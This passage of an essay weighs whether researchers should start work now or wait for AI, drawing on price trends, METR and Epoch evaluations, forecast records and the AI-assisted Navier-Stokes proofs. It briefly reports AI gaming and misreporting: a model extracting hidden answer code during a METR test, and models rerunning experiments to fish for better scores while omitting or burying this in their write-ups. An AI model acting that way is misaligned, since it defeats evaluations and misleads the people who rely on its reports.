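### Falling AI prices and the speed of research

To apply the wait calculation to AI, we need to know how quickly AI is speeding up research. The rate at which AI is getting cheaper is only an indirect measure of this. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

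If research became 13 times as fast each year, the threshold would be 12/ln 13, or about 4.7 months. Researchers who had to keep the tools they started with would finish any longer project sooner by waiting to start.

The threshold depends heavily on which prices one uses. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Those rates give thresholds of about 2.8 and 7.8 months. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from a 3.23-fold yearly fall on a mathematics competition to a 1,000-fold yearly fall at some levels of performance, which would put the threshold between just under two months and just over ten.

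A bigger problem is that these estimates measure the price of a fixed level of performance, not the speed of research. Suppose a mathematician pays $20 for an AI to attempt a proof and it fails. A year later, the same attempt costs about $1.50 and still fails. The mathematician can buy thirteen attempts for the original $20, which helps if one of them might succeed. But it doesn't help much if the proof needs a long series of steps done in order, or an idea the model never has.

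The price per test question also leaves out much of the cost of research. One reader commented to Roodman and Bye that finishing real work also takes retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. So a high test score at a low price is not enough to replace a researcher on such tasks.

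AI may also speed up only one part of a project. Suppose a biologist plans a year of animal experiments, followed by analysis that would now take another year. If AI makes the analysis 13 times as fast by the time the experiments end, a biologist who starts today finishes in about 13 months. Starting five months later would delay the result by more than four months, even if the analysis then took no time, because the experiments would still take a year.

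### Stalled growth and tasks that are still impossible

Someone who waits for better tools is betting that progress will continue. Suppose the researcher with the 41.2-month job waits a year, but computers stop improving on the first day. The job then finishes 12 months later than if it had started immediately. If progress continues as expected, the job finishes only 3.25 months earlier. If these are the only two possibilities, a year's wait brings the average finishing date forward only when the chance of continued progress is above 79%. The researcher can lose less time to a stall by checking along the way and starting as soon as progress stops.

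Heller's historical speed data show how an average growth rate can hide a stall. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) pointed out that Voyager 1 should be dated to the 1970s, when it was launched, and that nothing had supported the exponential trend for forty years. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and warns that small changes in the growth rate greatly change the predictions.

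Even steady growth does not make every kind of progress predictable. Frenkel notes that someone running simulations in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict fairly accurately how large a system today's computers could handle, but not the new algorithms that let researchers study rare events or run calculations that older methods did not allow.

New methods of this kind can make an impossible task possible. If current tools cannot do a task, N is infinite, and working on it directly achieves nothing until better tools arrive. Starting early then helps the researcher finish sooner only if they can do useful preparation, such as collecting data or working out how to check the answer.

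Early work can also lose its value when the tools change. *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, a One Useful Thing post, describes years spent building games that teach business skills, along with software for making more of them. After the AI model GPT-4 came out, written instructions to a chatbot could do much of what had needed custom software. "We could have waited," the post concludes, but it adds that the team could never have built the AI versions without first learning to make the games.

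## What a forecast of one to three years does and does not say

To work out the years gained, or the best time to start, a researcher needs to know when AI would deliver the same result. People who say that AI will do something in one to three years rarely specify what will have happened by then. Four things have to happen before an AI's result can replace a person's:

1. An AI system does the task in a test.
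2. AI systems do such tasks reliably.
3. Someone with access to a capable system, and enough computing power, sets it to this particular task.
4. Someone checks the result, and people start using it.

Most forecasts are about tests, because a test gives a score that anyone can compare with the prediction. But the years gained by doing the research now depend on when people could start using the AI's result, which may be days or years after a system first passes the test.

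### From a test score to a result that people use

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of what AI can do in tests, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

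METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months in the original measurements. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in three doublings, or one year. Many forecasts of "one year" use a calculation like this.

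Even success in a test can be hard to establish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts.

Succeeding half the time is also far from reliable. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks.

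Ordinary work is harder for AI than the tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks AI could complete with 80% success were 33 times as long in the test-based estimates as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months. A one-year forecast for a test would then mean nearly three years for similar work inside a company. This conversion is rough, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

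Errors in METR's measurements matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but if they double every four months, that moves a forecast by less than five months.

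A system that can do the task reliably still needs someone to use it. Tilloy (2026), in *The short age of dragon riders*, argues that the models inside OpenAI and Anthropic are a generation ahead of those the public can use. For example, OpenAI announced this summer that an unreleased version of its Astra model had solved ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. Mathematicians elsewhere could not have bought the same attempt. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them, so we can't tell from this how likely the model was to solve any particular one.

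Public models were able to prove one of those ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, once somebody asked them to, so a lack of access isn't always the obstacle.

Someone then has to check the answer. Of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues reported four days later that three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. A certificate guarantees only that the statement written in Lean is true, so a person may still need to confirm that the statement matches the original problem.

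How soon people use a result varies even within one batch of papers. Four other papers in the October release cited the release's partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, so that theorem was useful in mathematics immediately. Practical uses may take much longer. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the 372 results, but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. AI might speed this up by working out the applications itself.

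### Why the middle date misleads

A forecast can be about the right event and still mislead if people reduce it to a single date. Suppose an AI would deliver a usable result in year 2 with probability one half, in year 5 with probability one quarter, and in year 12 with probability one quarter. The median, meaning the earliest date by which the AI is at least as likely as not to have delivered, is year 2. The mean is

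½ × 2 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 12 = 5.25 years.

Someone who summarizes this forecast as "two years" has the median right, but leaves out a one-in-four chance of waiting twelve years.

As with the student of cancer diagnosis, the value of a project depends on the average number of years it gains. If a researcher finishes in year d and the AI would deliver in year A, this average is

Σ p(A) × max(0, A − d)

where p(A) is the probability that the AI delivers in year A. The table compares this with what people would calculate from a single date.

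| Researcher finishes in | Years gained, using only the median date | Years gained, using only the mean date | Average years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Year 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On average, a four-year project brings the result forward by two and a quarter years, even though it looks worthless going by the median, where the AI would finish two years before the researcher. Calculating the gain from the mean date gives too low a figure, because it counts a project that the AI beats by two years as a gain of minus two years when the gain is zero. These negative values cancel out some of the gain from the cases where the AI comes late.

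However, two of those 2.25 years come from the one case in which the AI takes twelve years, and another research group might find the answer before then. If one would have found it in year 6, the four-year project brings the answer forward by zero, one or two years in the three cases, for an average of nine months. A small chance that AI is very late therefore adds much value only when nobody else is likely to do the work.

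#### How wide the spread should be

Toby Ord thinks that AI forecasts should spread their probability over a very long period. In *Broad Timelines*, he estimates when AI will become "transformative", which he loosely defines as powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it happens between 3 and 100 years after he wrote in 2026.

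Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast must assume most of the others are wrong, and many are also very uncertain about their own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. He gives 2028 as the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but sees only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050.

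Ord objects to summarizing this as "four years", because most people would take it to mean between three and five. He concludes that people should plan for the whole range of dates instead of choosing the one they like or waiting until the uncertainty disappears. He recommends hedging against AI that arrives early, when the world is least prepared. But he thinks projects with a slow payoff, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD, can be extremely valuable if AI arrives late. He almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared artificial general intelligence was too close, but there turned out to be time for the book to have an effect.

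In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord kept his median of 2038 but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

AI can prove a great many lemmas without doubling the rate of scientific progress, so a mathematician's forecast for when AI will prove a particular lemma should be much earlier than 2038 and probably cover a much narrower range of dates. Ord's argument still applies to the shape of that forecast. The date can't be earlier than today, but it can be much later than expected if the lemma turns out to be harder than anyone thought, so the range usually extends further after the central estimate than before it.

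### How past forecasts have turned out

Most recent predictions underestimated AI progress, so this uncertainty is not a reason to think that AI will probably be late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says it would have worked well to assume that anything they predicted within six months would take six to eighteen.

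The table lists some of the predictions that were too slow.

| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
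| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He says he was wrong partly because he expected AI progress, which sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to its earlier rate. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

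Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, something the scenario put a year away would take sixteen months. That is a much smaller error than predicting 2054 for something that happened in 2026.

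For famous problems in mathematics, a forecast of one to three years may even be too cautious. djbinder recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's release in October 2026 included proofs for 90 of what AI systems consider the top 500 open problems. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than general proofs.

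Even if AI resolved open problems very quickly, some would probably remain after the forecast period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 100 open problems has a 30% chance of being resolved in any six-month period. The median wait would be about a year, but about twelve would still be open after three years. The chance could rise as AI improves, or fall if the remaining problems are harder.

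### How well AI does research from start to finish

The predictions in the table concern tasks with checkable answers. Much research also requires choosing a question, deciding which experiments to run and judging whether the results mean anything. Several tests from 2026 examined how well AI does these things.

#### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could make a discovery as good as one people had recently made. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to improve an AI model after its main training. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper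 that introduced this method.

Sol's method slowed training, and after adjusting for that, Epoch AI found that it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until they got better scores by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. A person would therefore have to check the work carefully before using it.

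Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorized details of the human method from their training data. They still failed to match it fully, so having the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

The test covered only one discovery, and Epoch AI chose one that had succeeded. Many human researchers would probably also fail to invent an equally good method with the same computing budget. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't replace the people who made this discovery, but weaker evidence that they are worse than a typical researcher.

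#### Judging ideas and doing office work

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the best designs from models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

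Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work came closer to an ordinary job. The 11 tasks in the October version included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. That could save a lot of time if the mistakes are easy to find, but otherwise someone may have to redo much of the work to find which requirements were missed.

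### Whether open-ended research needs its own forecast

Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI said in November that its models similarly did worse on real work assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. If the gap lasts, researchers will probably wait longer for AI that can do open-ended work.

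The way developers train AI helps explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts. It is much harder to use when nobody knows for years whether a research direction was good.

Tilloy, a theoretical physicist, agrees that the public models of November 2026 lacked "research taste". He thinks they did most technical tasks better than most physicists, himself included, but were worse than the best researchers at finding good questions and escaping dead ends. He expects this to change. He argues that models that learn by solving problems aren't limited to what people already know, and that developers have far more computing power than they used to train the current models. He therefore expects two more generations of improvement even if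 nobody has a new idea about how to build AI.

This is a good reason to expect better technical work, but it is less clear that it applies to taste, because the training Tilloy describes depends on problems with answers a computer can check. Models might learn to choose good questions as a by-product of solving many hard problems. METR's improving ratings suggest that at least some of this judgment improves with technical ability.

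AI could also close the gap by speeding up research on AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR investigation which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if this acceleration compounds, extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. It would fail if progress came to depend on the open-ended research that AI still does badly.

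Checkable and open-ended tasks therefore need different forecasts, and the one for open-ended tasks should have a later date and a wider range. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. Someone forecasting when AI will prove a stated conjecture can look at hundreds of recent examples. There is much less evidence about when AI will think of a conjecture worth proving, and a model released next month could already be good at it.

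Most projects contain both kinds of task. Suppose a physicist needs an interesting question and then a long calculation to answer it. If AI will be able to do the calculation in one year but won't be able to find such questions for six, it can't do the whole project alone for six years. A physicist who already has the question could give the calculation to AI and have the answer in one year. The one-year forecast is correct in that case only because a person found the question.

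## How later AI systems depend on research done now

The AI in that example could not start the calculation until a physicist had found the question. The redundancy argument assumes that such cases are rare and that a later AI would do just as well if today's researchers stopped.

AI systems learn from data that people collected and use methods that people invented. People also pose the questions, build the tests that separate right answers from wrong ones, and direct the work. Some projects need measurements that take years to make, however fast the AI is.

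A researcher choosing a project needs to know what it would add. Suppose an AI would solve a problem in year 3 if a mathematician publishes a new method now, and in year 5 otherwise. The method brings the solution forward by two years, even though the AI produces it. If the AI would solve the problem in year 3 either way, the method makes no difference to that problem.

### Data, and the proteins behind AlphaFold

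A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971, biologists have put the shapes they find into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which opened with seven. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold system could predict the shapes of most single proteins accurately. It had about 170,000 structures from the archive to learn from.

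Biologists also supplied the test. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP have asked entrants to predict protein shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can win by looking up the answers.

In 1990 the archive held only several hundred structures. If biologists had stopped determining structures then because they expected computers to predict them one day, the computers would have had very little data to learn from.

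AlphaFold depended on the archive but hardly on any one entry, since removing one of the 170,000 structures would have changed almost nothing. Researchers who built an open copy, OpenFold, found that it still predicted unfamiliar proteins remarkably well when they trained it on far fewer structures. DeepMind also added to the training data by having AlphaFold predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences and then training on those predictions.

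A biologist who worked out the structure of one more ordinary protein in 2017 couldn't have justified the work by how much it would improve AlphaFold. But the structure was still useful to anyone who needed it before 2020, for example to design a drug.

### Methods, and the Navier–Stokes proofs

A single new method can matter far more than a single protein, because it may make possible an approach that almost nobody else is taking. But sometimes AI draws on the methods of a whole field. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears, on a very early look, to use the full power of the Langlands program, a vast effort since the 1960s to connect number theory with the mathematics of symmetry.

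The Navier–Stokes proofs depend more on the work of a few identifiable people. The prize problem is to determine whether the equations for a fluid with friction can "blow up", meaning that the speed grows without limit within a finite time. The simpler Euler equations leave friction out. In the dominant approach, researchers find a likely blowup by computer and then prove that the errors in the computation are too small to matter. Quanta Magazine traces this approach to Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who simulated a fluid in a cylinder in 2013. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, used an approach that needed no computer.

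Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea. Write u for the fluid's motion, f for an outside force that pushes it, and N(u) = f for the equation that connects them. Start with a motion u₀ and a force f₀ that satisfy the equation. Then look for a small, finely detailed correction u₁ such that

N(u₀ + u₁) = f₀ + f₁

where u₁ makes the motion more extreme near the blowup time but the extra force f₁ is tiny. Repeating this with ever finer corrections makes the motion blow up in the limit. The hard part is to keep the total force smooth.

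At first the pair couldn't do that. In *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023), the force could be differentiated once but not twice, while the prize problem requires one that can be differentiated any number of times. With Fan Zheng, they proved blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (2024), again with a rough force.

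AI helped with the remaining step. In August 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster, working with several AI models, proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI's agents did the same for Navier–Stokes on 5 September. Both teams built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to the one Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng had suggested, and notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work. The agents could read a saved copy of the internet, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), so they could have found the published papers themselves.

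#### The dispute over credit

Nobody disputes that published work helped OpenAI. Buckmaster's concern is his unpublished work with Alpöge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports his allegation that OpenAI heard about their progress and then took up the same method. In Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster says almost nobody else he knew of was using a smooth force, so hearing that OpenAI had used one was "a bright red flag".

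Buckmaster had also put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he asked whether the company had trained its model on them and got no answer. He adds he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. The company said in its 8 September announcement that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. A day later it called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the project's earlier drafts.

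OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said its model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The public record doesn't show whether the drafts had any effect.

OpenAI acknowledges that rumors of the pair's success prompted it to start. It tried all the open Millennium problems, and moved its agents to Navier–Stokes after they had solved the Euler equations with no outside force. Live Science quotes Tao's warning on Mastodon that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions, because a mere rumor can set off such an effort. If they do, later AI systems will have less to build on.

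#### The proof without a force

A blowup with no outside force would also have settled the prize problem, because a force of zero is smooth. In September it was unclear whether anyone could extend the method that far because, as Scientific American noted, the force was crucial to it. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof for Navier–Stokes with no force, again with heavy use of AI.

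They took another route, which Tao describes as one of the expected paths. The method is to use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. This is closer to the approach that had dominated since Hou and Luo than to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers.

The prize problem thus had at least two solutions within AI's reach in 2026. If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had never developed their method, somebody might still have solved the problem only ten weeks later, though that figure is speculative. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent months on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas before they found the second proof, and without the September result fewer people might have worked on the problem. But OpenAI might have found a proof without a force sooner if it had kept all its agents on that version.

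The two proofs are good evidence that AI used earlier human research and that one particular line of that research was not the only way to reach a proof. They don't show that AI could have succeeded without either line. Even the experts didn't know in advance which line would succeed. In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported on results that challenged AI's promise on these equations and suggested "a more human path forward".

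People are now building on the AI's work. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of OpenAI's argument in readable form and claimed no original mathematical contribution. By 27 November they had produced a simpler proof, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which keeps two of OpenAI's ideas but removes several stages of OpenAI's construction. People and AI systems that work on the equations next can start from this simpler proof.

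### Questions and tests

OpenAI's agents also started from a question that a person had already made precise. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem. It lists four exact statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. OpenAI gave different statements from this list to separate groups of agents.

Most research has nothing like this to start from. A doctor who wants to know why some patients recover faster than others has to decide what counts as recovery, which patients to compare, and what result would prove an explanation wrong. If the doctor makes these decisions now, an AI can start on the rest as soon as it is able to. This helps little if the AI could have made the same decisions in an afternoon, but it helps a lot if nobody would otherwise have thought to ask the question.

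A good method for checking answers can help with thousands of questions at once. Metz explains in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that Lean began as a tool for human mathematicians, but AI systems now learn to prove theorems with it. Metz adds that this kind of training is difficult in philosophy and ethics, where it is hard to define a right answer. Someone who found a reliable way to check answers in such a field might help AI become good at it sooner.

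AI may eventually design these tests too, but METR's November results suggest that it can't yet design them well. Until it can, building tests is probably among the work AI is least likely to make redundant. The tests have to be well designed, since a model can learn to pass a carelessly designed one by cheating.

### People who can direct the work

The alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two ways of thinking about joint research in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, a problem needs a certain amount of work, and it doesn't matter who does it. Written as a formula,

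R = H + A

where R is total progress, H is what people contribute and A is what AI contributes. In the multiplicative model, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction and judge the output. How much it achieves depends on how well they understand the subject:

R = H × A

Here H is people's understanding, and A is the progress AI makes per unit of that understanding. Suppose people have 10 units now and can gain one more by doing research this year.

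| Model | Progress with 10 human units | Progress with 11 human units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with A = 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,011 | 0.1% |
| Multiplicative, with A = 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10% |

If AI then becomes ten times as productive, the eleventh unit still adds only 1 in the additive model but adds 1,000 in the multiplicative model. So if the multiplicative model is right, better AI makes this year's research more valuable, not less, contrary to the redundancy argument.

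Gietelink Oldenziel calls both models highly simplified. Taken literally, the multiplicative formula implies that AI achieves nothing when people understand nothing, but AI systems already produce decent mathematics with little or no human help. One reader of the post finds AI useful only for questions they can almost answer already, because they can then spot wrong answers. This reader also suggests that some people's competence is negative, in which case AI would multiply their mistakes.

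Another reader doubts that skill at supervising will remain the bottleneck for long. Using the numbers above, with A as progress per year, the extra unit of understanding adds 200 units if people direct the research for two more years, but only 25 if AI takes over after three months. This reader would rather work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Better oversight would let people safely use stronger models on everyone's problems, whereas expertise in one problem helps mainly with that problem. The reply in the thread is that nobody can yet measure the danger well enough to say when oversight is adequate, and learning to do so requires basic research.

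The Navier–Stokes work gives some support to each side. Before OpenAI began its effort, Alpöge and Buckmaster had got as far as the Euler equations with a smooth force, with weaker models than the one OpenAI later used. Their knowledge of the field seems to have made those models much more productive. OpenAI's researchers carried ideas between groups of agents, but they used Codex to pick out and combine the most useful ones, so AI was already doing part of the directing.

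The multiplicative model probably describes much of today's research, especially where answers are hard to check. It is uncertain how long this will last, which is a reason to prefer learning that becomes useful within months over expertise that takes ten years to acquire.

### Measurements that take calendar time

Some data take years to collect, however capable the AI is. A reader commenting on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives the example of aging research, arguing that most of it consists of collecting data about very slow processes and that an AI will solve aging more easily if more of those data exist when it arrives. The reader therefore disagrees with the many people who expect AI to solve aging and conclude that human research on it is pointless.

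Suppose researchers need to follow 5,000 people for ten years to learn which early signs predict dementia. Waiting three years for an AI to design a better study would get them the answer sooner only if that study needed less than seven years of data.

A future AI might speed up dementia research, for example by finding a blood test that reveals in one year what would otherwise take ten. But somebody would have to check that the test predicts dementia, and the quickest way is to use stored samples from people whom researchers have already followed for years. The slow studies that supply these samples are therefore useful whether or not AI finds a faster method.

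Long-term studies are the clearest exception to the premise that AI can manage without present work, because no later system can go back and take blood samples in 2027. But not every long-term study is justified. A new one may add little if researchers elsewhere have followed similar people since 2010, and one that measures the wrong things may be useless.

### Leaving unfinished work for AI to continue

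Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that an alignment research project can be worth starting even if the researcher expects AI to arrive long before it could pay off. People may need alignment results by a deadline, and even a hopelessly incomplete research program gives them something specific to hand to a later AI. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to work on.

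Nesov therefore thinks it reasonable to prioritize research that would take people decades to make practical without AI. His main example is agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. People can better direct an AI's work in such a field if they already understand the field well, so he wants as much partial progress as possible beforehand. This argument applies even if AI is certain to arrive soon.

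Somebody does have to hand the work over to the AI systems. One reader of the post warned that AI companies will assign their agents only to research that their leaders respect. Another replied that outsiders can use nearly the same models themselves, and a third said that the companies have far more computing power and might withhold their best models. OpenAI did solve Navier–Stokes with a model that outsiders couldn't use. But researchers can hand over their work themselves if it needs only a few runs of a public model.

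Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on the post, thinks that expecting AI soon makes long-term research about ten times less useful. He gives no calculation, so the figure is a guess, but some reduction is plausible because an AI that can finish a theory may need only a little help to start one. Even a tenfold reduction would leave the work with some value, whereas the redundancy argument implies it has none. If a project's value fell from 30 units to 3, the researcher should switch if the best alternative is worth 5, but carry on if it is worth only 2.

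It therefore matters a great deal what else researchers could do with their time, and this is the basis of Charbel-Raphaël's best objection. If powerful AI is months or a few years away, deep theory takes time from testing and monitoring existing systems, or from policy work. Nesov shows that partial progress has some value, but not that it is the best use of the time. Nesov's argument is strongest for ideas that nobody has written down. A few weeks spent describing the problem, what people have tried and why it failed may give an AI most of what it needs, while a fifth year of work on the same theory probably adds much less.

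Charbel-Raphaël also worries that the theory may be wrong, and that giving it to an AI could entrench bad ideas. How serious this is depends on whether anyone can check the results. OpenAI had some of its agents try to prove that fluids with no outside force never blow up, which the November proof shows is false. This used computing time but did no lasting harm, because no valid proof existed for those agents to find and other groups were trying different statements. Agent foundations has no equivalent of Lean, so an AI could elaborate a mistaken theory for a long time before anybody noticed.

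Charbel-Raphaël suggests giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. Another reader, more sympathetic to Nesov, also gives top priority to a way to verify an approach. Recording failures and doubts along with the theory would also help, since an AI that gets only the promising parts has less reason to question the theory.

Finally, Charbel-Raphaël points out that Nesov's argument is convenient for people who already do long-term theory, because it implies that short timelines are no reason to stop. This is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make it false. Researchers can check for self-deception by asking what they would do differently if they believed it. Someone who expects an AI to take over their work in two years should be writing down open questions, failed attempts and ways to recognize success. If they are working exactly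 as they would if no AI were coming, Nesov's argument is probably not their reason for continuing.

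## Research needed before the more capable systems exist

Leaving work to a later AI only makes sense if people can use that AI safely. Sometimes people need a result to build or use the AI safely, so they can't wait for the AI to produce it.

### Deadlines

Delaying research usually causes a steady loss. More people die each year that a life-saving treatment is late, but doctors can still use it whenever it arrives. Some research has a deadline instead, which is a date after which the result is worth nothing, or on which harm occurs unless people already have the result. Engineers testing a spacecraft's heat shield have a deadline, for example, because finding a flaw the day after launch can't help the crew.

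Let V be everything at stake, including any harm the result would prevent. Let P₁ be the chance that the result is ready by the deadline if a researcher works on it, and P₀ the chance that it is ready without that researcher. The value of the work is then

V × (P₁ − P₀)

Speeding up this research helps only if the result then arrives before the deadline. If the deadline is the end of 2030, bringing a result forward from 2035 to 2031 achieves nothing, while bringing it forward from January 2031 to December 2030 secures all the value that depended on being on time.

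Suppose a company will switch on a powerful AI on 1 January 2030, and everyone knows this for certain. The AI could work out in an afternoon how to make systems like itself safe, but if its developers need to know this before they switch it on, the answer will come too late. The redundancy argument therefore fails here even though its forecast is perfect. It fails in the same way for any other research that is needed before the AI arrives.

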